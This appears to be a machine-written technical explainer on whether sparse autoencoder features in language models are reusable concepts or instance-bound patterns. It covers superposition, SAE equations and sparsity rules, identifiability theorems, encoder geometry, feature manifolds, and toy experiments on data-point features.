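# Whether sparse autoencoder features are reusable concepts or instance-bound patterns

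## What a sparse autoencoder extracts and what the question asks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes a list of numbers from inside a larger network, such as a language model, and approximately reconstructs it. It builds each reconstruction from a few units, called features, out of a stock of thousands or millions. Researchers tend to give each feature a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "harmful requests", and treat it as a concept that the larger network uses. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) describes a famous case in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature and used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every response.

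*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. It is unclear whether SAE features meet this standard. A feature labeled "harmful requests" might fire on harmful requests of every kind, only on those that share some phrase, or only on texts much like a few in the SAE's training data. Anyone who wants to use the feature to detect harmful requests needs to know which of these it responds to.

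### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Image models do the same with patches of a picture. In some layers, each number in the list is the output of one artificial neuron, so a natural first step is to work out what each neuron responds to.

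Neurons in a neural network are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

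The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. On this view, a network can store more features than its activation vectors have dimensions because each feature gets a direction in the space of possible vectors rather than a neuron of its own. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Directions that aren't exactly at right angles interfere, so when one feature is present, features with overlapping directions look slightly present too. If every feature is rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false readings.

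Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it began to store the others as well, in overlapping directions.

That proves superposition can occur. It is less certain that superposition explains the polysemantic neurons in large language models, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues show that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. In their argument, a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, never coincide and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network predicts perfectly in A and has to guess among three tokens in the other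 situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. An SAE is an attempt to recover that list.

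### The equations

Write *x* for an activation vector with *n* numbers, and let the SAE have *m* features. Usually *m* is much larger than *n*. Bricken and colleagues went from 512 neurons to as many as 131,072 features, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on activation vectors from OpenAI's GPT-4. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature fires:

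$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights with one row per feature. Multiplying a row by *x* gives a score for how well the vector matches that feature's pattern, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each score up or down by a learned amount. The function $\sigma$ then sets most scores to zero. What remains is $f(x)$, a list of *m* strengths, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector:

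$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature *i*, a list of *n* numbers which the decoder multiplies by the feature's strength $f_i(x)$ and adds to the total. The offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the same for every input, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss:

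$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the sum of squared differences between the original vector and the copy. In the second, $S$ is a penalty that grows as more features fire, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The number of features active on one input is called L0. Some designs drop the penalty because their $\sigma$ already limits L0, and some add a term to revive features that have stopped firing.

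Four sparsity rules recur in the literature. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the third of them:

- ReLU with L1 sets negative scores to zero and penalises the sum of the remaining strengths.
- TopK keeps the *k* highest scores for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of vectors, *k* per vector on average, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.
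- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, zeroes any score below it, and penalises L0 directly.

The choice of sparsity method affects what it means when a feature is inactive. An L1 penalty penalizes the size of activations as well as their number, so it also weakens features that are clearly present. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces JumpReLU to avoid this side effect. TopK keeps only the *k* highest-scoring features on each token, so a score that is high enough on one token can be too low on another where more features score highly. A feature can therefore miss an instance of the concept it seems to represent because *k* other features scored higher.

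The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. It has no term for meaning, so any pressure to reuse features comes from limits on how many the dictionary contains and how many can be active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features, so each feature had to help reconstruct a great many vectors. Without such limits, the pressure disappears. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1 could reconstruct every vector perfectly by spreading its directions densely over the whole space, and would be "completely structure-less". *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that an SAE without the sparsity term could memorise its training data. Real SAEs lie somewhere between these degenerate cases and an ideal dictionary of concepts, and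 low loss alone does not show where.

### Three things called "feature"

Much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from using the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of object that interpretability researchers call features: neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits. A different division matters more for the question of reuse.

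An SAE feature is one row of the encoder together with one direction of the decoder, and anyone with the trained weights can look it up. Several papers call it a latent to distinguish it from whatever it may represent. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as a learned feature of the SAE "rather than a feature of the data", and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for a ground-truth concept that the model operates on.

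The second object, the underlying feature, is an assumption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as $x = Az$ in the notation above, where the columns of $A$ are the network's own directions and $z$ is a sparse list of how strongly each is present. Nobody can look up $A$ or $z$ in a real language model to check this. Elhage and colleagues found it hard even to define an underlying feature, and used a working definition of a property that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact.

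A feature's label names a human concept. The label usually comes from automatic interpretation. In Anthropic's version, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes it, a language model reads texts on which the feature fires, writes a description, and then uses that description to predict firing on other texts. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual firing. Peng, Movva and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality that an input may or may not have. They call a feature interpretable when its values track the presence of a single concept.

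Any two of the SAE feature, the network's underlying feature and the human label can fail to match. An SAE feature may fit its label well but correspond to nothing the network uses, because the SAE may have learned regularities in the training text that don't affect the network's output. It may also match an underlying feature exactly but have the wrong label. An underlying feature may have no human name; Barez and colleagues count such machine-specific units as concepts if they are coherent and reusable. "SAE features are concepts" therefore combines at least two claims, one about the network and one about the label. Reuse is easier to test than either, because it concerns how the SAE feature behaves, and much of that can be measured directly.

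### Five properties of a reusable concept

For SAEs, a reusable concept is a feature that tracks one property across varied inputs and has the same function wherever it fires. This definition contains five separate requirements. Bricken and colleagues tested most of them individually, and their Arabic script feature is a good example.

*Specificity* (precision, in statistics) is the share of a feature's firings on which the proposed concept is present. For a feature proposed to represent Arabic script, the script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. Specificity rose with the strength of firing, from 25% for the faintest activations to 98% for the strong ones. A specificity score therefore means little without the activation cut-off used to calculate it.

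*Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature fires. In one sample of text, the Arabic feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired at exactly those places. Such gaps can come from feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with narrower ones, or from feature absorption, where a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs.

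A third requirement is that the feature still activates when the wording or domain changes. High sensitivity on text from one source may only show that the source always discusses the subject in the same vocabulary. A stricter test keeps the concept fixed and changes the words, the language or the genre. The reverse test keeps the words but removes the concept, in which case the feature should not activate.

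The fourth is return in an independent training run. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) formally defines this ideal, calling an SAE identifiable if separate trainings with unlimited data yield approximately the same dictionary and strengths, apart from trivial differences of order and sign. In practice, comparing runs requires a criterion for when two features count as the same. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg use two criteria to compare a learned feature with an underlying one, and both also work for comparing features between runs. The first is whether the features' directions nearly coincide. The second is whether the features fire on the same inputs, which they measure with F1, a score that is high only when specificity and sensitivity are both high. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from different random starting weights, trained an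 SAE on it, and found a close match, a feature whose firing correlated at 0.91 with the original's.

The last requirement is that a feature have the same causal effect across contexts. Researchers can test for causal effects by removing or increasing a feature's contribution and observing how the network's output changes. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens, over the full range of firing strengths they displayed. Barez and colleagues suggest asking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the output, whether activating the feature alone produces the concept, and whether the effect stays within the concept. Reuse also requires consistency, so a direction that makes the model mention bridges in travel writing but has no effect in an engineering report does not qualify.

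None of these properties guarantees the others. For example, a feature that fires on every instance of the word "bank" might appear in every training run but never fire on sentences that use "lender" instead.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature is labeled "bridges", and a researcher tests it on 10,000 passages, 300 of which are about bridges. The feature fires on 100 passages, 90 of which are about bridges.

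| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About bridges | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| About something else | 10 | 9,690 | 9,700 |

Specificity is 90/100, or 0.90, and sensitivity is 90/300, or 0.30. The feature passes the specificity test but fails the sensitivity test. Someone who looked only at the passages where it fires would not discover this failure, because those passages don't include the 210 misses.

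The 0.90 also depends on the test set. Only 3% of its passages are about bridges, so the feature does thirty times better than chance. If the set had contained only 400 passages, including the same 300 about bridges, a feature that fired at random would have scored 0.75.

The feature may have missed 210 passages because "bridges" is the wrong label. If all 90 hits concern suspension bridges, and the set holds 95 passages about those, then for the concept "suspension bridge" specificity stays at 0.90 and sensitivity rises to about 0.95. The feature would then match a concept well, but a narrower one than its label suggests. Alternatively, all 90 hits may contain the word "span", and the feature may just detect that word. Or other bridge features may cover the passages this one missed. The two scores for "bridges" are the same in all three cases, so distinguishing between them requires changing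 the inputs.

A case that Gao and colleagues discuss has the same shape. A unit fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description that covered every instance of "stop" earned a high score from automatic interpretation. Each firing did fit the description, and the many silent instances of "stop" counted for too little. (Gao and colleagues grade the description and not the feature, which swaps the terms: their "precision" corresponds to the feature's sensitivity and their "recall" to its specificity.)

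### Grades of instance-bound pattern

The alternative to a reusable concept is an instance-bound pattern, and features can be instance-bound to different degrees. At the extreme, a feature's direction represents a single training example, and the feature fires on that example and near copies of it. Researchers have found such data-point features in toy models.

A feature can also be tied more loosely, to a surface cue such as a word, a phrase or a piece of formatting. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on the token "bank" in any context, where a better dictionary would have separate features for "investment bank" and "river bank". Whether this counts as a failure depends on the label, since the feature is reusable as a detector of the word "bank" and instance-bound only if someone has labeled it "financial institution".

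Last, a feature can be tied to one training set. This is the hardest grade to notice, because such a feature may behave impeccably on every input drawn from that set. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer a homely picture of how it might arise. A person who looks out of the window each day and sees a tree by a sidewalk might coin the single word "sidewalktree". If the two never appeared apart, no amount of looking out of that window would separate them, and the same holds for an SAE whose training data always present two things together. (A feature that disappears when only the random seed changes has an even weaker standing, since the training set does not pin it down either.)

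### Which evidence bears on which property

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often make claims one step stronger than their evidence supports. By their account, a trained SAE establishes only that a sparse description with low reconstruction error exists, not that it is unique. A good automatic interpretation score shows that the label predicts when the feature fires on new text, but does not establish the feature's causal role. An intervention shows an effect only on the prompts tested. Claims about reuse need the same care, because each kind of evidence bears on only some of the five properties.

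| Kind of evidence | What it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical arguments | Return in another run; match to underlying features | Whether real networks satisfy the assumptions |
| Synthetic experiments | Match to underlying features that the experimenter built in | Whether real networks resemble the toy |
| Reading activating texts | Specificity | Sensitivity; causal effect |
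| Changed wordings, languages and datasets | Sensitivity; survival; dependence on surface cues | Causal effect |
| Repeated training with new seeds, data or dictionary sizes | Return; ties to one training set | Whether a feature that returns is a concept or a stable surface cue |
| Random baselines | Whether a good score on another test reflects anything the network learned | Every property of the individual feature |
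| Interventions | Causal effect | Prompts nobody tried |

The answer may also differ between features, even within one SAE. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those on which a feature fires, then checked whether the feature fired on them too. They tested 2,061 features from an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, after excluding rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Most scored well, but the scores covered the whole range. Among the 1,347 features with the best interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

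## Mathematical arguments about when reusable features must be found

If a network builds its activation vectors in a certain way, every good dictionary must contain many of the same features, whatever the random seed. Peng and colleagues prove three theorems to this effect in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. AI produced the final proofs, which come with versions checked by Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It is still unknown whether real networks meet the theorems' premises, and several other groups have theories in which real networks don't meet them.

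### The premises

The theorems assume that $x = Az$, meaning that every activation vector $x$ is a weighted sum of the network's own directions. Each of the *M* underlying features, which Peng and colleagues call atoms, has a fixed direction $a_i$ of length 1 and a strength $z_i$ that depends on the input. The strengths are never negative, and at most *K* of them are above zero on any one input. Under this assumption, the activation vectors for all texts about tennis contain the same "tennis" direction, and only its strength varies.

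It must also be possible to work backwards from the sum to the strengths. The condition for this is that some constant $\gamma > 0$ satisfies

$$\lVert Av \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$$

for every list *v* with at most 2*K* nonzero entries, positive or negative. The 2*K* comes from comparing two explanations of the same vector. If the lists *z* and *z′* both gave *x*, their difference would have at most 2*K* nonzero entries, and *A*(*z* − *z′*) would be zero. By the condition, *z* − *z′* would then be zero too, so the lists would be identical.

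Superposition does not rule out recovering reusable features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a million features, with 100 present at once. They estimate that a nonlinear procedure could recover the features' strengths from about 920 dimensions, while a purely linear one would need about 20,000. Both estimates assume that the unknown constants in the formulas equal 1. A typical language model has about 4,096 dimensions, which by these estimates is enough for the nonlinear procedure but far too few for the linear one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* cites older work on sparse coding to suggest that an SAE's nearly linear encoder is too simple to recover the right strengths even when the dictionary is known.

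The theorems also require the learned dictionary to meet the read-back condition, and it is poorly understood whether trained SAEs do. A dictionary meets this condition if every pair of its directions has an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2*K* − 1). For *K* = 32 that limit is about 0.016, roughly the typical overlap between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so a large dictionary will have pairs above it even when read-back is possible. A more informative experiment would add up a few randomly chosen directions from a trained SAE and check whether a solver can identify them.

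The remaining premise, richness, requires features to combine in sufficiently varied ways. If the strengths of any *K* underlying features are plotted against each other, over all inputs that contain no other features, the points must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices through zero. For *K* = 2, with "tree" on one axis and "sidewalk" on the other, no finite set of straight lines through the origin can cover all the points. If trees and sidewalks never occur together, any points lie on the two axes and richness fails. It also fails if "sidewalk" is always exactly twice as strong as "tree", because the points then lie on one sloping line. No finite set of inputs is rich when *K* is above 1, because each point lies on some line through the origin, so the premise is an idealisation.

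### When the dictionary is unique

Theorem 1 compares the network's own dictionary with a rival that has *m* features, uses at most *k* at a time, satisfies the read-back condition and reproduces every activation vector exactly. If the network's features are rich, the rival must be the same dictionary in a different order whenever any of these holds:

- *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*
- *k* < *K*
- *m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*

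It follows that no exact rival can use fewer than *K* features per input, and that a rival with fewer than *M* features must sometimes use at least 2*K*. For almost every choice of directions, this second minimum is much higher. Another theorem by Peng and colleagues implies that in 3,072 dimensions, a rival with 10% fewer features would have to use at least 309 on some input, provided it still has more features than dimensions.

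The proof is easiest to see with *K* = *k* = 2. Vectors that combine "tree" and "sidewalk" in varying strengths spread over part of a plane, and the rival dictionary can reproduce them only if two of its directions span that plane. The same goes for "tree" and "dog". The two planes meet only along the "tree" direction, so the two rival pairs must share one direction, and it must lie along that line. Repeating the argument for every feature recovers the whole dictionary.

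Theorem 1 does not cover rivals that have more features than the network and also use more of them at once. Researchers choose an SAE's size and sparsity without knowing *M* or *K*, so they can't tell whether their SAE is such a rival. Real SAEs also reconstruct activations only approximately.

### What a dictionary that is too small recovers

Theorem 2 deals with approximate dictionaries that have fewer than *M* features. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature *i* is present on a random training input, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the *m* most common. Consider a dictionary of *m* features, at most *K* active at once, whose average reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers every feature for which

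$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

A reusable feature is recovered when some SAE feature matches its direction and, with a suitable threshold, its firing. The constant *C* depends on how close the match must be, but not on *m* or *M*.

Instead of richness, this theorem requires regular training data. Each input must contain exactly *K* features. For any two features, when one is present, the other must be absent with at least some fixed probability, which excludes the "sidewalktree" case. For any set of features that occurs, the strengths must spread over all combinations of values between 0 and 1.

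If these premises hold, common features appear in every good dictionary trained on the same data. They also appear in dictionaries trained on different datasets if they are common in both. Peng and colleagues tested both predictions on real SAEs and found many matches.

The guarantee is weak. Suppose the *i*th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to 1/*i*². Then *T*(*m*) is roughly proportional to 1/*m*, and the guarantee covers about the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ features. Even if *C* were 1, that would be 100 features in a dictionary of 10,000 and 1,000 in a dictionary of a million. For *K* = 32, the lowest sparsity setting in the main SAEs of Peng and colleagues, the steps of the proof give a *C* above 10^3000, so the guarantee applies only if the features left out practically never occur. This number reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of SAEs, which recovered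 far more features in the same researchers' simulations than the bound guarantees. The case for recovery at realistic sizes therefore rests on experiments rather than on the proof.

### Parent and child features

Some features never occur without another. Every text about dogs is about pets, if "pet" is a feature, so "dog" and "pet" violate the rule that any two features must come apart. Theorem 3 covers this case for families made up of one parent and two children. Whenever the family is present, the parent and exactly one child are active. With $p_i$ now standing for the probability that family *i* is present, and *T* adding up the probabilities of the less common families, a dictionary of *m* features recovers the parent and both children if

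$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor)$$

The division by three is there because each family takes up three features.

Here the theorem promises only that the SAE features fire on the right inputs. Their directions can differ from the network's, because for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_{\text{pet}}\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,a_{\text{dog}} = (z_{\text{pet}} + \lambda z_{\text{dog}})\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,(a_{\text{dog}} - \lambda a_{\text{pet}})$$

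Both sides have two active features that fire on the same texts, so reconstruction and L0 are the same for both. But on the right-hand side, the direction for "dog" has some "pet" subtracted from it. A researcher who steered with it would push the network towards dogs and away from pets. A feature can therefore detect its concept perfectly without having the causal effect its label suggests.

Peng and colleagues also use this example to explain feature splitting. If the dictionary has room for only one feature for the family, the best choice is a blend that fires on every pet. With room for two, "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog" are a better choice, so no feature fires on all pets. With room for three, a feature that fires on all pets can return. They therefore predict that general features lost as dictionaries grow should return in still larger ones.

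### Colours and shapes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives an example in which an SAE does better by learning combinations. A network represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. One possible dictionary has 6 features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and each input activates two. Another has 9 features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and each input activates only one.

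To compare them, suppose that the six underlying directions are at right angles to each other and that each colour or shape, when present, has strength 1. A blue square is then $a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}}$, with squared length 2.

| | Separate colours and shapes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Features active (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths (L1) | 2 | about 1.41 |
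| Error on a blue square, if training had none | 0 | at least 0.67 |

A dictionary of separate colours and shapes and a dictionary of their combinations both reconstruct perfectly, but the combinations incur a lower L0 or L1 penalty. A TopK SAE with *k* = 2 has no such penalty, so its objective favours neither. With *k* = 1 it has to learn combinations, because a single colour or shape accounts for only half of the input's squared length.

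The two dictionaries handle a blue square differently if the training data contain none. The separate dictionary can learn "blue" from circles and triangles and "square" from red and green squares, and both features fire on the first blue square. The combination dictionary has eight features, none of them for a blue square. Even if all eight can fire at once, their best mixture leaves a third of the squared length of the blue square's vector unexplained. "Blue circle" plus "red square" minus "red circle" would reconstruct it exactly, but SAE feature strengths can't be negative.

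Theorem 1 does not rule out the combination dictionary, which uses one feature at a time when *K* is 2, because the theorem's richness condition fails in two ways. No input is both red and blue, and the strengths of colour and shape cannot vary independently.

Separate colour and shape features need not be found here because their strengths are locked together. If "blue" and "square" always have equal strength, all blue squares lie along one line, and a single direction can reproduce them. If their strengths vary separately, blue squares spread over part of a plane, and no single direction is enough. The argument about intersecting planes then works even though red and blue never occur together, because blue occurs with several shapes and square with several colours. Any exact dictionary with two features active at a time must contain the six separate directions, even when blue squares are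 missing from the data. Theorem 2 also allows colours that exclude each other, but it requires strengths to vary.

The same applies to the pet example. If "pet" is always as strong as the "cat" or "dog" it occurs with, the features "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog" already reproduce everything with one active feature, and a larger dictionary gains nothing from a separate "pet" feature.

The strengths of two features could plausibly be locked together. One of Peng and colleagues' example features is whether a text mentions Rafael Nadal, which sounds closer to a yes or no than to a matter of degree. To check for locking, an experimenter could estimate the "blue" direction from texts without squares and the "square" direction from texts without anything blue, then measure both strengths across many texts about blue squares. If the two strengths always rise and fall together, the theorems don't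 rule out a "blue square" feature.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a version of the missing-combination test on synthetic data, and their SAEs failed it. The failures largely remained when they replaced the SAE's encoder with a solver that searches for the best sparse list for each input. The same solver succeeded almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. This suggests that the main problem is wrong directions in the learned dictionary.

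### Which concepts an encoder can pick out

The theorems of Peng and colleagues allow the strengths to be any sparse function of the input, but an SAE has to compute them with its encoder. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each type of encoder can find only concepts whose geometry suits it. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK feature fires in wedge-shaped regions, which suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of features for every input, as if all concepts had equally many dimensions.

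To test this, Hindupur and colleagues made clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate. The researchers' own SAE, whose features fire depending on distance from a learned point, scored 1 on both. In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the number of dimensions in which the cluster varied.

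These clusters differ from the features in the theorems because each point belongs to only one cluster, whereas underlying features add together. Clusters are also unusually hard to separate with flat boundaries in two dimensions. However, F1 scores for ten image classes also differed between SAE designs on activation vectors from the image model DINOv2, so the choice of encoder seems to matter outside toy data too.

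*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly which concepts a ReLU encoder can separate. It treats a concept as a set of activation vectors and uses the set's convex hull, the smallest region that contains the set and has no dents or holes. Apart from a technicality about boundary points, one feature can fire on all of a concept's vectors and no others if and only if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of all the other vectors. Several features that must all fire together can separate more concepts, because the concept's hull only has to contain no vectors from outside the concept.

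Suppose a network stores temperature as a position along a line. One feature can pick out "hot", at one end. "Mild" lies between cold and hot, so picking it out takes two features that overlap only in the middle. No group of features can jointly pick out "extreme temperatures", meaning hot or cold, because features that are all active on both hot and cold vectors would also be active on the mild ones between them. An SAE would need separate features for hot and cold, and each would miss half of the concept. Someone who found only one of them might conclude that the network has no general concept of extreme temperature, when the limitation is in the encoder.

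Zhang and colleagues' condition describes what an encoder could represent, but training may still fail to find it. Testing the condition for a single feature means checking whether a linear classifier can separate labelled vectors without error. The test needs many more texts than there are dimensions, because in *n* dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling of *n* + 1 points. The classifier should also be tested on new texts.

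### Continuous features

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one smoothly varying property. They found that the activation vectors for temperatures, ages, colours and days of the week lay along smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved a vector gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" vectors to the centre of the "Thursday" vectors, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the model appears to use the curve.

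A circle shows what an SAE can do with such a shape. Place *N* directions evenly around it, with *N* at least 3. Every point lies on a direction or between two neighbours, and a mixture of those two reproduces it exactly. The sum of strengths, averaged around the circle, is

$$\frac{N}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{N}$$

This comes to 1.27 for 4 features, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Under an L1 penalty, adding features therefore lowers the loss slightly, and each feature covers a smaller arc. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on a circle and found this behaviour, which they call tiling. The loss kept falling until dozens of features shared the circle.

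Rotating all *N* directions by the same angle changes neither the average loss nor the reconstruction. Two training runs could therefore differ in every feature on the circle and fit equally well. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as one reason why SAE features change from run to run. The features from different runs might still span the same plane, and repeated training can test whether they do.

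Tiling could also use up features that an SAE needs for other things. Michaud and colleagues model training as the problem of dividing *N* SAE features among the underlying ones. If every underlying feature is simply present or absent, each needs one SAE feature, and the SAE learns them in order of frequency, much as in Theorem 2. Suppose instead that the *i*th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving it *n* SAE features lowers its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta < \alpha$, the number of underlying features that the SAE finds at all grows only as

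$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE ten times larger finds only about 5.4 times as many underlying features. In a simulation where only the most common underlying feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million underlying ones, because most of its other features tiled the continuous one.

It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way, since nobody knows α or β for a real network. Michaud and colleagues also found that tiling soon stopped helping when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. Variation in strength thus seems to discourage tiling, as it discourages combination features. Researchers could measure this variation by checking how much the vectors for one day of the week or one colour differ in length along the relevant directions.

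Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and looked for small groups of features that captured a whole manifold, but found none. Reconstruction kept improving until they used many more features than the manifold has dimensions. For the manifold of calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

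Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary underlying features can produce curves too. They ran an SAE for one of Google's text-embedding models on the 366 dates of a leap year. The strengths of 12 month-related features were enough to reproduce the loop that the dates form in the model's original vectors. If the features for neighbouring months are both active around the turn of a month, a loop appears without any curved feature in the network.

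The two accounts differ in the number of dimensions they need. Twelve separate month features have 12 independent directions. A true circle lies in a plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. A dictionary that tiles the plane therefore fails the read-back condition for every *K* above 1, and the uniqueness theorems do not apply to it. Counting the dimensions that the dates occupy would help decide between the accounts. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that a few dimensions describe their manifolds well, which favours real curves there. The month features come from a different model, and Peng and colleagues chose them by inspection, so both accounts could be right in different cases.

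Suppose a feature covers one patch of a continuum and fires on years from about 1983 to 1991. It could do so in every genre and language, which would make it far more general than a data-point feature. But the network may treat 1982 and 1983 almost alike, and another training run could put the boundaries elsewhere. The feature is then a reusable detector whose boundaries depend on the training run. A "Wednesday" feature has a better claim to be a concept because language divides the week into days. For the years, Bhalla and colleagues would look for meaning only in the whole group of features that covers the continuum.

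They also suggest that strengthening a single patch feature pushes the vector off the curve instead of along it. If so, strengthening the 1983–1991 feature moderately should make a model generate text about the 1980s, and strengthening it further should make the model behave erratically, while moving the vector along the curve should keep working. An intervention could test this directly.

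## Synthetic experiments in which the true features are known

In a synthetic experiment, researchers invent the features and build every input from them. They can then compare what a network has learned with those features, which nobody can do for a language model. The idea of a data-point feature comes from an early experiment of this kind. The "features" in that experiment are directions that the network itself uses, and no SAE is involved.

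### Data points as features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, took the compression network of Elhage and colleagues and trained it on a limited number of examples, *T*. Each example *x* is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so about 10 features are active in each example. The researchers then rescaled every example to length 1. The network compresses *x* into two numbers and tries to rebuild it:

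$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column *i* of *W* is the direction the network gives to feature *i*, and *h* is the position of the whole example in the two-dimensional space.

When *T* was small, the columns of *W* showed no clear pattern when plotted, but the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network represented each example with its own direction and had no clean directions for the features. When *T* was large, five of the features formed a pentagon, and the network mostly did not represent the rest. Henighan and colleagues call the directions "single data point features" when *T* is small and "generalizing features" when it is large.

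To follow the change between the two, they measured how much of the space each example has to itself, which they call its dimensionality:

$$D_{X_i} = \frac{\lVert h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{h}_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}_i$ is $h_i$ rescaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how strongly all the examples, including example *i*, extend along that direction. The result is 1 if no other example extends along it, and shrinks as others extend further along it. For a regular polygon in two dimensions, the result is 2/*T*, because the squared cosine between the corners averages one half. Replacing *h* with the columns of *W* in the formula gives the dimensionality of a feature.

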